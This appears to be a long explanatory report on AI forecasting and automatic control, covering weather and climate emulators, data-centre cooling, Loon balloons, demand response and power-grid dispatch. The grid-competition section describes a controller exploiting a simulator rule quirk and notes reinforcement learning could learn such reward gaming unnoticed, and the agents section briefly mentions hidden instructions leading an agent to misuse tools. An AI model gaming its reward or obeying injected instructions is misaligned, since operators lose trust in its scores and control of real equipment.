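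Cyclone forecasts show how much an AI's accuracy depends on its training data. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the location of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but underestimated their peak winds. ERA5, a dataset used to train FGN, also underestimates them. Google DeepMind (2026) reports much better results, on intensity as well as track, from a version of WeatherNext that also trained on records of actual cyclones. Its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

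Another possible remedy is to simulate the missing events. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly changed the starting conditions in a simulation of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms could supplement the training data, but they are only as realistic as the model that produces them.

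Distribution shift can also come from the instruments. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system that supplies AIFS with its starting conditions. The new conditions were more realistic, but they differed from those in AIFS's training data. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that this raised the old version's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%. ECMWF discovered the problem in tests and retrained the model with five months of prototype data. Even so, *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports errors 30% higher in parts of the Arctic, at least when measured against the new system's own estimates. A utility that replaces its sensors could similarly increase a grid controller's errors without noticing.

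### Why a good forecaster can be a bad controller

An AI that controls a system must predict what its own actions will cause. A model that has learned which events tend to follow which can be excellent at forecasting and still predict the opposite of an action's real effect.

Imagine a lake where algae sometimes bloom and use up the oxygen at night, suffocating fish. The staff have aerators, which pump air into the water, and they usually switch them on when they see a bloom. An AI trains on 1,000 nights of records. These list whether the aerators were on and whether fish died, but nobody wrote down the blooms. The full history, including the part the AI cannot see, is as follows:

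| | Fish deaths with aerators on | Fish deaths with aerators off |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with a bloom | 36 of 180 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Nights without a bloom | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 780 (0%) |
| All nights (what the AI sees) | 36 of 200 (18%) | 10 of 800 (1.25%) |

The AI correctly learns that fish die on 18% of nights with the aerators on and 1.25% of nights with them off. These forecasts will be accurate as long as the staff keep running the lake as before. But if the staff ask the AI to choose the setting with the fewest deaths, it will leave the aerators off every night. Fish will then die on 100 of the 200 bloom nights, compared with 46 under the staff and 40 if the aerators had always been on.

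The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(deaths | on) is the chance of deaths on nights when the aerators happen to be on, which is 18%. P(deaths | do(on)) is the chance if somebody switches them on regardless of the conditions. Blooms occur on 20% of nights, so:

- P(deaths | do(on)) = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 0% = 4%
- P(deaths | do(off)) = 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0% = 10%

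Recording the blooms would help, and so would switching the aerators on or off at random on some nights. With more nights of the same records, the AI would only learn the misleading percentages more precisely. Its forecasts also stop being accurate once it takes over, because the death rate with the aerators off rises from 1.25% to 10%.

Weather models avoid this trap because hardly anyone tries to change the weather, so their training data also contain almost no deliberate interventions. Michalak and Platt give an example from aviation. An AI can predict where aircraft will leave long-lasting condensation trails, which warm the planet, and satellites can confirm whether the trails formed. But if an airline reroutes a flight, nobody can observe what would have happened on the original route. The warming that the detour prevented has to be estimated with an uncertain physical model.

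Some evidence also suggests that learned weather models respond to disturbances differently from the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to infer past weather from present weather. This should be practically impossible, because processes such as friction erase information, and physics-based simulations become unstable when run in reverse. Yet one network was skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The learned models also lacked the very rapid growth of tiny disturbances that limits physics-based forecasts.

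Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both oddities to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. This seems to be part of why the models forecast so well: they learn the typical effect of small eddies on large weather patterns without the fast-growing errors that eddies introduce. When the team ran the version of Pangu-Weather with one-hour steps, small disturbances grew more realistically, but forecasts stayed skilful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version with 24-hour steps. A feature that improves forecasts can therefore make a model less accurate about how the atmosphere reacts to disturbances, which is a problem for a controller that relies on the model to predict the effects of its actions.

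The evidence is mixed. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment by Hakim and Masanam in which AI weather models predicted how the atmosphere responds to local disturbances unlike any in their training data. Forecast scores do not show whether a model can predict such responses, so engineers have to test those predictions directly.

### Climate emulators and ecological models

A *climate emulator* is a learned model that imitates decades of climate instead of days of weather. Because it is fast, it could serve as a simulator for training a climate controller, but it would have to respond correctly to the controller's changes.

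*Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (Falasca, 2025) describes how to test whether an emulator correctly predicts the effects of an intervention. Researchers push one variable slightly, run the model many times, and compare the average with that of undisturbed runs. If the pushes are small, their effects add up. For example, if a single push cools the planet by 3 hundredths of a degree in the first year, 2 in the second and 1 in the third, repeating it every year would cool the planet by 3 hundredths in the first year, 5 in the second and 6 in the third. An emulator that gets the single push right can therefore predict many longer interventions, but any error in that response will carry over to all of them.

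In one such test, researchers warmed patches of ocean in an emulator called ACE2 and measured how the planet's energy balance changed. According to Falasca, ACE2 did not reproduce this relationship accurately, although later work fixed this particular problem. Falasca's experiments with a small artificial climate help explain why such responses are hard to predict. A network that could observe every variable learned the correct responses from data alone. When some variables were hidden, success depended on which variables the designer chose to model and how well the model represented the rest. The real climate also has variables that nobody observes, like the missing algae in the lake example.

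*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) tested eight emulators that received only ocean surface temperatures and sea ice as inputs. Most of them correctly showed the stratosphere cooling over recent decades, although neither input could have caused it. The cooling was largely due to greenhouse gases and ozone loss. The emulators had learned the trend without its causes, so they could not be trusted to show what would happen if those causes changed. This is a particular problem for using them to plan stratospheric aerosol injection.

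More historical data of the same kind cannot fully solve this problem. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that the record contains only one slow response to human influence, in which the various causes changed together. Developers can train emulators on simulations that vary the causes separately. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026), an ocean emulator reproduced both the average and the variability of a climate that was new to it, a simulation of conditions about 6,000 years ago. This result is encouraging, but the emulator was compared with another computer model, and agreement between the two does not show that either matches the Earth.

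Ecological models have far less data to learn from than weather models. ERA5 provides about 54,000 six-hourly pictures of the whole atmosphere between 1979 and 2015, while an annual survey of a fish stock over the same period provides 37 counts. Instruments can measure carbon exchange between land and air continuously, but according to Michalak and Platt there are only about a thousand measuring towers worldwide, and each represents about one square kilometre. AI models estimate the rest from satellite and weather data, but poorly covered ecosystems have few measurements to check those estimates against. The lake's problem is also common in ecology. Managers tend to restrict fishing when stocks are already in trouble, so a model that doesn't account for this could wrongly predict that restrictions harm fish.

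The effects of an action are easier to predict on a power grid. Engineers know the equations for how electricity flows, so a solver can calculate what disconnecting a line will do, even if nobody has disconnected it before. A learned model can then supply the forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine, which it can do well. It doesn't have to learn from old records what happens when a line is disconnected.

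### Three checks before a forecast triggers an action

1. *Error in rare states.* Developers should withhold the most extreme events from training and score the model on them separately, counting misses as well as average error. Small samples limit what this can establish. If a model misses none of 20 independent storms, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Operators should repeat the test whenever sensors or input data change.

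2. *Honesty of stated uncertainty.* Events to which the model gives a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time, in rare states as well as ordinary ones. Wessel and colleagues divided the number of heat records that occurred by the number forecast. The result was 0.97 for WeatherNext 2, which is nearly perfect, and 1.48 for ECMWF's uncorrected physics-based ensemble, which predicted far too few. But a model can be honest about one quantity and overconfident about another. Rasp and colleagues found that WeatherNext 3 gave too narrow a range for cyclone intensity. A grid controller with that fault would keep too little power in reserve.

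3. *Accuracy on past interventions.* The manager should collect past actions, give the model only what was known beforehand, and compare its predictions with what happened. The most informative cases are those in which the state of the system did not determine the action, such as randomized trials, scheduled maintenance and breakdowns. At the lake, these would include bloom nights when the aerators failed. Grid operators have many suitable cases. Nobody has yet carried out sustained aerosol injection, and the nearest substitute is a large volcanic eruption, which releases its particles in one burst instead of over many years.

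## Measuring what automatic action adds over advice

An AI may predict the effects of its actions well but add little by carrying them out itself, because people who promptly followed its advice would get most of the benefit. The clearest test is to run the same AI in both roles on the same equipment. Google came close to doing this in its data centres, where an AI first advised staff on cooling and later set the controls itself.

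### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Servers in a data centre turn electricity into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. The best setting for each piece of cooling equipment depends on the other settings and on the weather. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes groups of neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One group predicted how efficiently the data centre would use energy, and two others predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid unsafe recommendations. In a test at one live data centre, cooling used 40% less energy while the recommendations were on, and efficiency worsened again as soon as they were off.

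The staff still had to vet each recommendation and carry it out. They told the developers that they had learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling over more machines, but that following it took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could have similar savings without the manual work. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced a version that acts directly, in a closed loop:

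1. Every five minutes, the AI, which runs in the cloud, collects a snapshot from the sensors.
2. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. It discards combinations that break the safety limits and selects the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the selected actions against a separate set of limits.
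5. The control system carries them out, and the next snapshot records the results.

The announcement lists eight safeguards:

- continuous monitoring for violations of the safety limits
- an automatic switch to a neutral state after a violation
- a smooth handover during that switch, to prevent sudden changes
- the two checks on each action, one in the cloud and one on site
- constant communication between the cloud and the equipment
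- estimates of uncertainty, so that the AI takes only actions in which it has high confidence
- conventional rules as a fallback controller
- a human override that takes precedence over anything the AI does

This is bounded action. Google also deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating envelope and accepted smaller savings in return.

### Reading the 30% figure

The automatic system initially improved energy use per unit of cooling by 12% over the historical baseline, and by about 30% nine months later. This gain can't all be credited to autonomy, and the earlier 40% doesn't show that advice works better. The 40% came from switching recommendations on and off at one site, while the 30% came from comparing several sites, run under tighter limits, with their own past performance.

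Gamble and Gao do not report how much advice would have saved at the same sites in the same months, or whether the staff were already following recommendations during the baseline period. If the staff were following them, the 30% saving came on top of what advice had achieved, but if not, advice could have delivered part of it.

The rise from 12% to 30% is not direct evidence for autonomy either, because the AI acted automatically throughout those nine months. Its training data, however, grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Part of the rise may also come from the way Google drew the graph, which shows a "trailing twelve-month" figure. If that means an average over the previous year, the smooth improvement on the graph could be a single early jump. A system that had saved 12% for a year and then jumped to a constant 36% would show 30% after nine months, since (3 × 12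 + 9 × 36) / 12 = 30.

Google was also reporting on its own product. The announcement omits how often the safeguards intervened, which a manager would want to know before copying the design.

### Trials with a proper comparison

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system in much more detail. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a supplier of building controls, to cool a university campus and a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the program evaluated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and sensor readings over the next 15 minutes.

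The program used disagreement among the ten networks as its measure of uncertainty. It added the standard deviation of their predictions to the average prediction before checking it against an upper limit. If water had to stay at or below 45°F, an average prediction of 44.5°F would pass with a standard deviation of 0.3 but fail with one of 0.7. Among the options that passed, the program usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for disagreement. About 5% of the time it tried a promising but uncertain option to learn from the result.

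For three months at each site, the program and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The program used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the complex, and it stayed within the sensor limits about as often as Trane's controller did.

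These savings are smaller than Google's 30% but much better supported. They may understate the benefit to an average building, because engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the trial. But they cover only the plant that chills the water, and a change there can make fans elsewhere in the building work harder. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) warns about tests confined to part of a building's heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The savings also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that more training data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather may explain this, and any of these could also have contributed to the rise in Google's savings.

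The trial also had the same kind of problem as the lake with the aerators. Trane's controller followed fixed rules, so its records contained little evidence of what other settings would do. Early versions of the model made accurate predictions but almost ignored the settings, so they were useless for choosing between them. The engineers discovered this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as expected. They eventually trained the model only on data from days when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much from Trane's controller.

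Acting can therefore improve an AI's model as well as the system it controls. Staff could produce similar data by carrying out equally varied recommendations, but Google's staff had found that too much work. Experimenting on live equipment also has risks. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the company trained its controller on past and simulated data, partly because learning on the real system could have led to unsafe temperatures.

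*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent deployment at a commercial data centre in China. The researchers trained a controller on historical records and let it run the fans and water valves in two server rooms for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. The operator let it control only 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room at first, then 6, then all 11. The units used 14–21% less energy, relative to the servers' consumption, than under conventional controllers, and the AI never violated a safety limit.

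That result may overstate the energy saved, because the controller slowed the fans and opened the cold-water valves slightly wider, which can raise energy use in the part of the cooling system that wasn't measured. Also, 2,000 hours without a violation are consistent with a true rate of up to about one every four weeks (at 95% confidence, if violations occur independently). Energy savings alone would be a poor test, because in a test room with 22 servers, two other learning methods used less energy but let the air get too warm.

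Such deployments are still uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trial with Trane as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### Balloons in uncertain winds

Loon, a sister company of Google, used stratospheric balloons to provide internet access. A balloon could only rise or sink, so the controller had to steer it by finding a height where the wind blew the right way. The controller had wind measurements only from along the balloon's recent path, and forecasts for elsewhere were not always accurate. In *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020), Loon's chief technology officer describes a controller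 the company developed with Marc Bellemare's team at Google AI. Engineers trained it on tens of millions of simulated flight hours and enclosed it in a separate layer of safety checks.

In July 2019 the new controller kept a balloon over Peru closer to its target than Loon's older software kept a second balloon nearby. The two were then compared over the Pacific for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, with the aim of keeping balloons within 50 kilometres of a fixed point. The new controller kept its balloons in range more often and used less power. The old one tended to steer quickly towards the target, overshoot and turn back, while the new one let balloons drift anywhere inside the permitted area. Loon then adopted the new controller for normal operations, but the company closed in 2021, so its operating record is short.

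Advising human operators was never a realistic alternative to automatic control for Loon's balloons. The longest flight lasted 312 days, and a controller that makes one decision a minute would make about 450,000 decisions in that time. But the balloons are a poor precedent for controlling the atmosphere, because they had no noticeable effect on the wind and a bad decision put only one balloon out of range.

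### The same equipment with and without a button to press

The trials with Trane, in China and at Loon all compared a learned controller with an older one that was also automatic. They show that learning can improve on fixed rules, but they can't show how much automatic action adds over advice. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment that did not need sophisticated AI.

*Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a 17-month experiment with a Canadian electricity company and about 1,000 households. Three or four times a month, each household received a request to use less electricity for three hours, in return for a few dollars. The company chose the times at random for each household. One group had to turn appliances down by hand. A second group had devices that let them do this from a phone. A third group had the same devices, but the company turned the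 appliances down automatically unless the household objected.

| | Average cut in electricity use |
|---|---|
| By hand | 5.3% |
| By phone | 4.8% |
| Automatic, with an override | 26.3% |

Most people didn't bother to cut their electricity use by hand or by phone. Neither technology nor speed explains the gap between the second and third groups, because both had the same equipment and households had 21 hours' notice. Larger rewards made no statistically significant difference, and the few people who achieved large cuts by hand or by phone opened the app on more than half of all days. Bollinger and Hartmann's *Welfare Effects of Home Automation Technology with Dynamic Pricing* reports a similar pattern in an earlier field experiment, where home automation reduced demand more than twice as much as an alternative technology.

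A factor of five is probably too high for a control room, where paying attention is the operators' job and they have more at stake than a few dollars. But Google's staff were professionals too, and they also found following the recommendations too much effort.

### Speed, frequency and freed attention

Automatic action can improve on advice in three ways. It can take effect sooner, it can make more adjustments than people have time for, and it can free their attention for other work. A simple formula separates these gains:

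extra gain = *N* × [(1 − *p*)*v* + *p* × *f* × *v* + *p* × *c*]

*N* is the number of recommendations per year, and *v* is the value of carrying one out immediately. Staff carry out a share *p* of them, lose a fraction *f* of the value through delay, and spend time worth *c* on each. The first term is the value of the recommendations that nobody carries out, usually because there are too many. The second is the value lost to delay, and the third is the cost of staff time.

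Suppose a cooling system makes a recommendation every five minutes, or 105,120 a year, and each is worth $2. Staff carry out a quarter of them, each one minute late, which loses a fifth of the value. Carrying one out takes two minutes of work at $30 an hour, so *c* is $1. Now suppose a single annual decision, such as a fishing quota, is worth as much as all 105,120 recommendations combined. Its date is known in advance, so staff can spend 40 hours on it at the same wage without delaying it.

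| | Cooling, every five minutes | One decision a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value if every action is immediate | $210,240 | $210,240 |
| Lost because staff skip actions (frequency) | $157,680 | $0 |
| Lost through delay (speed) | $10,512 | $0 |
| Cost of staff time (attention) | $26,280 | $1,200 |
| What automatic action adds | $194,472 | $1,200 |

Automatic action adds 92% of the possible value in the first case and 0.6% in the second. The cooling figure is somewhat high, because a setting that staff chose an hour ago often still helps somewhat. Automatic action can also save less staff time than it seems to. For the trial with Trane, engineers and building managers had to write 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on sensor readings. Some of these limits conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action, so the engineers had to find and fix the conflicts.

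Speed matters little in this example, but it can determine the outcome when there are only seconds to react. In the last seconds before the Spanish blackout, *f* would have been close to 1.

The $1,200 review of the annual decision also serves as a check on the AI. This check matters more for quotas than for cooling because a bad quota may stand for a year, while a bad cooling action can be replaced five minutes later. If an error would wipe out the year's value, preventing one every 175 years would cover the cost of the review.

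## Handing over dispatch and switching on electricity grids

Some decisions on a power grid come up every few seconds and others once a day or once a season, so no single level of autonomy suits them all. Operators still make most of the slower decisions. Whether to give an AI more of them depends on how much better its choices would be and on whether simulator tests can show that it is safe.

### What operators decide

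An operator's main task is *dispatch*, which means deciding which power stations run and how much each produces. The cheapest combination often overloads a line. Operators can then *redispatch*, paying a power station on one side of the bottleneck to produce less and one on the other side to produce more. They can also *curtail* wind and solar farms, ordering them to produce less than the weather allows.

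Switching is a cheaper remedy. Lines and generators meet at substations, where they connect to metal bars called busbars. A substation with two busbars can work as one junction or as two, and moving a line from one bar to the other changes the routes electricity can take. Switching uses no fuel, but there are too many possible arrangements for a person to compare. A substation with ten connections has 512 arrangements, and ten such substations together have about 10²⁷.

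The N-1 rule limits all these choices, and a grid can break it even when no line is overloaded. Suppose line A carries 100 MW, and line B carries 70 MW and has a limit of 120 MW. Engineers can calculate from the layout of the network that 60% of A's flow would move to B if A failed:

flow on B after the failure = 70 + 0.6 × 100 = 130 MW

The operators therefore have to act before anything goes wrong. If they cut A's flow to 80 MW and leave B's unchanged, B will carry 118 MW after the failure, which is within its limit. Control-room software runs this kind of check every few minutes for a long list of possible failures.

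| Time available | Typical decision | Who or what decides now |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Disconnect faulty equipment, steady the voltage | Relays and generator controls |
| Seconds to minutes | Correct the frequency, cut off customers in an emergency | Automatic systems with fixed rules |
| Minutes to hours | Switch lines, redispatch, curtail | Operators, helped by software |
| A day ahead | Choose which power stations will run | Markets and operators |
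| Weeks to months | Schedule maintenance | Planners |

### How much better decisions could save

ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, put the cost of redispatch and similar measures at about €4 billion in 2023. That is roughly €1.50 per megawatt-hour of electricity used in the EU, so even software that eliminated this cost would make little difference to most bills.

The theoretical savings from switching are larger. In 2008 Fisher, O'Neill and Ferris calculated that disconnecting some lines in a standard test network with 118 nodes would reduce the cost of generation by 25%. Disconnecting a line can help because electricity divides among all available routes, so one weak line can limit how much the stronger ones carry. The 2008 calculation left out the N-1 rule, but Hedman and colleagues found a year later that switching could still save money when the grid had to satisfy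 it.

Most of these savings come from better decisions, which an operator with good advice and a few minutes to spare could also make. A serious error could also cancel the savings. The Spanish employers' federation CEOE estimated that the 2025 blackout cost Spain €1.6 billion. If an AI cut the EU's redispatch bill by a tenth, one additional blackout of that size every four years would offset the entire gain.

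### A competition for grid controllers

Researchers use simulators because it would be too risky to let an untested program practise on a national grid. The best-known test is Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE started in 2019. A program runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps, usually for a week or more. At each step it receives the load on every line and can switch lines on or off, change the connections inside substations, adjust generators' output, curtail wind and solar power, or use storage. It fails if the grid collapses before the run ends.

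The 2026 edition, from the European research project AI4RealNet, used a network with 118 nodes, 186 lines and 62 generators. A line disconnects at once if its load exceeds twice its limit, or if it stays overloaded for more than three steps, or 15 minutes. The overloaded Swiss line could last about that long in 2003. A simulated opponent also disconnects lines without warning, for about two hours at a time. Operating costs, including the cost of any blackout, determine 80% of the score, and the share of available renewable energy that the program uses determines the rest.

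One entry did well without any learned decision rule. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, report that their controller completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test. When it expects serious overloads, it works as follows:

1. It lists possible actions. Some come from a library of 907 substation arrangements that relieved overloads in earlier simulations. Others come from the line-failure formula above, which also predicts the effect of switching a line off deliberately, and from an optimization program that adjusts generators, renewables and storage.
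2. It simulates the next ten minutes for each action.
3. It ranks the results, rewarding spare capacity and penalizing overloads hundreds of times more heavily, especially on lines that are close to disconnecting.
4. It takes the best action and adds others if the simulation shows that the combination is better still.

The controller made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds each. An engineer can look up which alternatives it evaluated and the predicted effect of each, which is much harder with a neural network that goes straight from measurements to an action.

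It still failed in 19 of 208 weeks, about one in eleven. The scenarios are deliberately harsh. In the 764 weeks that the researchers ran themselves, a program that did nothing completed only 152, while their controller completed 706. But no country would accept a blackout about every eleven weeks.

### The lines it kept switched off

Part of the controller's success came from a quirk in the competition's rules. The network had three regions, each with a list of lines that the opponent could attack. The opponent cancelled an attack if any line on the region's list was already off. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore had their controller keep one line per region switched off whenever the grid was not too heavily loaded.

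Over the 764 weeks, the number of attacks fell from 2,378 to 62. Completed weeks rose only from 679 to 706, so most of the controller's ability did not depend on the trick. The policy saved 60 weeks that the controller would otherwise have failed, but it also lost 33 that the controller would otherwise have completed.

The same habit would usually be harmful on a real grid. Having one line already off does not make a storm less likely to hit a region, and it leaves less capacity to absorb the next failure. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that an attacker who could choose another target might exploit that weakness.

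The rule even made reconnecting lines, a sensible practice, look bad. A program that only reconnected lines completed 92 weeks, 60 fewer than the program that did nothing, and suffered almost three times as many attacks. Each time it repaired a region, the region became open to attack again. Someone who trusted the scores might conclude that operators should not reconnect lines.

The researchers found the quirk, exploited it on purpose and published the effect. A program trained by reinforcement learning could learn to exploit it without anybody noticing, since fewer attacks would bring more reward. Before trusting a simulator score, a grid manager should therefore change any rules that don't apply to a real grid, such as the cancelled attacks, and run the test again. If the score falls sharply, the controller's original score depended heavily on those rules.

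### Do learned controllers do better?

Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried adding learned components to their controller. A network that proposed actions did not measurably improve the score, and another that ranked them only matched the hand-written formula. A third, which chose actions directly without the simulated comparison, did worse after training than before. The researchers limit their findings to the models they tested.

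Other teams have had more success on a smaller network with 14 substations. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. Their best version kept the grid running for an average of 98.43% of a four-week scenario. The figure was 91.80% for a well-tuned program using PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that doesn't look ahead, and 10.5% when no action was taken.

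These figures do not show that learning beats the controller that kept lines off. Surviving 98% of steps on average differs from completing 98% of scenarios, and a grid with 14 substations is far easier to manage than one with 118 nodes. Much of AlphaZero's strength also seems to come from looking ahead, because a version that searched without a learned network to guide it still survived about 90% of the time.

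The choice of reward mattered more than the choice between AlphaZero and PPO. The best version of AlphaZero used a simple reward for surviving. AlphaZero lasted only 56% of the scenario when its reward combined several goals. An engineer who tried to describe good operation more fully could therefore end up with a controller that blacks out the grid sooner.

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, also trained a PPO controller on a 14-substation grid, but theirs completed only 37 of 100 three-week scenarios. They recorded the choices it made when the grid was under stress and used them to fit a *decision tree*, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The tree completed 59 scenarios. The PPO controller chose partly at random among the actions it favoured, whereas the tree chose the most common ones.

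The tree has only 100 possible endpoints, so an engineer can read it, but that doesn't necessarily make it safe. In one scenario that it completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. It also relies much more on how the substations are arranged than on how heavily the lines are loaded, so it could select a poor action when a familiar arrangement carries unfamiliar loads.

On present evidence, grid managers can get good switching decisions without an opaque controller, because a program can simulate the options and compare the results. Machine learning may become more useful on larger networks, where there are too many options to search, but managers could still run its proposals through the same simulation before acting on them.

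### Language-model agents

Language-model agents for power grids usually leave the calculations to a conventional solver. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that analyse possible failures, relieve overloads, read records of past faults and schedule household appliances.

Most of the evaluations used standard test networks, simulated tasks or recorded data. In these tests, the agent's actions affected at most a simulated grid, and any feedback came from the simulator. The results are therefore little evidence of how the agent would handle a broken sensor, an outdated network map or a switch that failed to move. Some agents can also undo a bad action in the simulator, but on a real grid, reversing a switching command doesn't undo a blackout it has already caused.

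The survey's evidence on rare events is about GAIA, an assistant for dispatchers. Even when its recommendations were correct, they could come late or convey too little urgency. These problems would matter more in a control room with 15 minutes left to act than in a written report.

Al-Refai and colleagues also found that developers typically check whether an agent's plan is feasible but do not prove that the agent cannot take an unsafe step. The British research agency ARIA has funded work on such guarantees. Connecting an agent to more tools adds another risk, because a malicious instruction hidden in a document it reads could lead it to misuse them. The survey recommends separate permissions for advising, supervising and operating equipment. An agent that only gives advice would then have no access to a switch, even if someone tricked it into trying to use one.

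*新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* ("New Study Proposes a Framework for Language-Model Agents in Grid Dispatch"; 朱, 2026) describes a plan from Zhu Jizhong's team at South China University of Technology to introduce these agents gradually. They would first help with demanding tasks such as forecasting and fault analysis, then work across several control desks, and finally carry out coordinated dispatch under human supervision. At every stage, the agents would have to stay within a set of safe actions and pass N-1 checks, and people could take over.

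### What AI does on working grids

The clearest report of an AI changing the state of a working grid comes from Xinchang, a county in Zhejiang province, eastern China. On 12 June 2026, local solar panels were producing so much electricity that some of it flowed back from the local network towards the main grid. According to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), an AI agent trained by reinforcement learning issued commands to stop hydropower units and automatically changed how five local lines were running, which ended the reverse flow.

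Xinhua does not say whether a dispatcher approved the agent's actions, so the pilot could have been either bounded action or approval. Other utilities should find out which it was before citing it as a precedent, because the answer determines how much the pilot shows about autonomy.

Xinhua reports that local use of renewable energy rose by about 32% from the previous year. That figure does not isolate the AI's effect, because sunshine, demand and the number of solar panels may also have changed. Stopping hydropower to make room for solar power saves energy only if a reservoir can hold the water for later. The risk was modest because the five lines ran at 10 and 35 kilovolts (kV), far below the 400 kV of Spain's main network. An error would therefore probably have affected only one area, and staff could have restarted the hydropower units.

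In Hangzhou, the capital of the same province, people remain in charge. 张, 张 and 张 (2026), in *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* ("Hangzhou Gets an AI Dispatcher"), describe a hot August day when a large substation risked overloading. The shift leader, Mo Yajun, typed the problem into a computer. The AI produced a map of the load and a plan for supplying the district by other routes, and Mo's team issued the orders. Mo said this was at least half an hour faster than working out the plan by hand.

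That half-hour benefit comes from advice alone. The power company also says dispatch has become more than three times as efficient and supply capacity has risen by 18.2%, but 张 and colleagues do not explain how the company calculated either figure. A dispatcher in the nearby city of Pinghu told China Daily (2025) that a similar assistant had cut the time needed to look up information by 30%.

A larger system on the Yalong River in south-west China coordinates hydropower, wind and solar power. It forecasts the river's flow up to 60 days ahead and drafts several operating plans within minutes, and professionals choose among them, according to 新华社's *给千万千瓦级清洁能源基地配上AI“指挥官”* (2026) ("An AI Commander for a Clean Energy Base"). People in the industry expect "AI assists, people decide" to remain the rule for quite some time, according to the newspaper 经济参考报's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026)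 ("An AI Dispatcher Arrives for the Summer Peak").

China is nevertheless preparing for more automation. On 1 December 2026 its energy regulator published a list of 93 AI projects. 徐 and 张 (2026) report in *国网浙江电力6个项目入选国家能源局“人工智能+”能源试点项目清单* ("Six State Grid Zhejiang Projects Join the National AI Energy Pilot List") that one of them aims to develop a system for large cities that covers every stage from sensing the grid's condition to controlling it.

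Poor communication with small equipment may limit such systems more than the quality of the AI does. Five provinces in southern China had about 87 gigawatts (GW) of small-scale solar power in September 2026. An energy company manager quoted in 经济参考报's *电力如何被调度？* (2026) ("How Is Electricity Dispatched?") said that data on the panels' condition often did not reach the control centre, instructions did not reach the panels, and nobody received confirmation of the results. Without those connections, even an excellent controller could not operate the panels.

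Local switching after a fault is already automatic in many places. The system opens the switches on either side of the fault and supplies customers outside that section by another route. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that such systems at several American utilities had reduced the number of customers who lost power in a fault by up to 45%.

These systems can fail when the equipment does not respond. On 6 September 2026, a 10 kV line in Shaoxing, also in Zhejiang, developed a fault, and the switch that should have isolated it jammed. 朱 and 钱 (2026), in *开关拒动仍能自动隔离 浙江配网“自愈”能力再升级* ("Automatic Isolation Works Even When a Switch Jams"), write that older software would have stopped and waited for staff. The new software moved outwards to the next switch and isolated a larger area. This was its first success in a real fault, so its reliability is still unknown. But its strategy, including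 the order in which it tries the alternatives, is simple enough to write down and test.

### The American rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the main grids of the United States and much of Canada. One standard requires grid operators to staff their real-time control desks with NERC-certified people. The standard allows AI to give advice, but it assumes that a qualified person is present and responsible.

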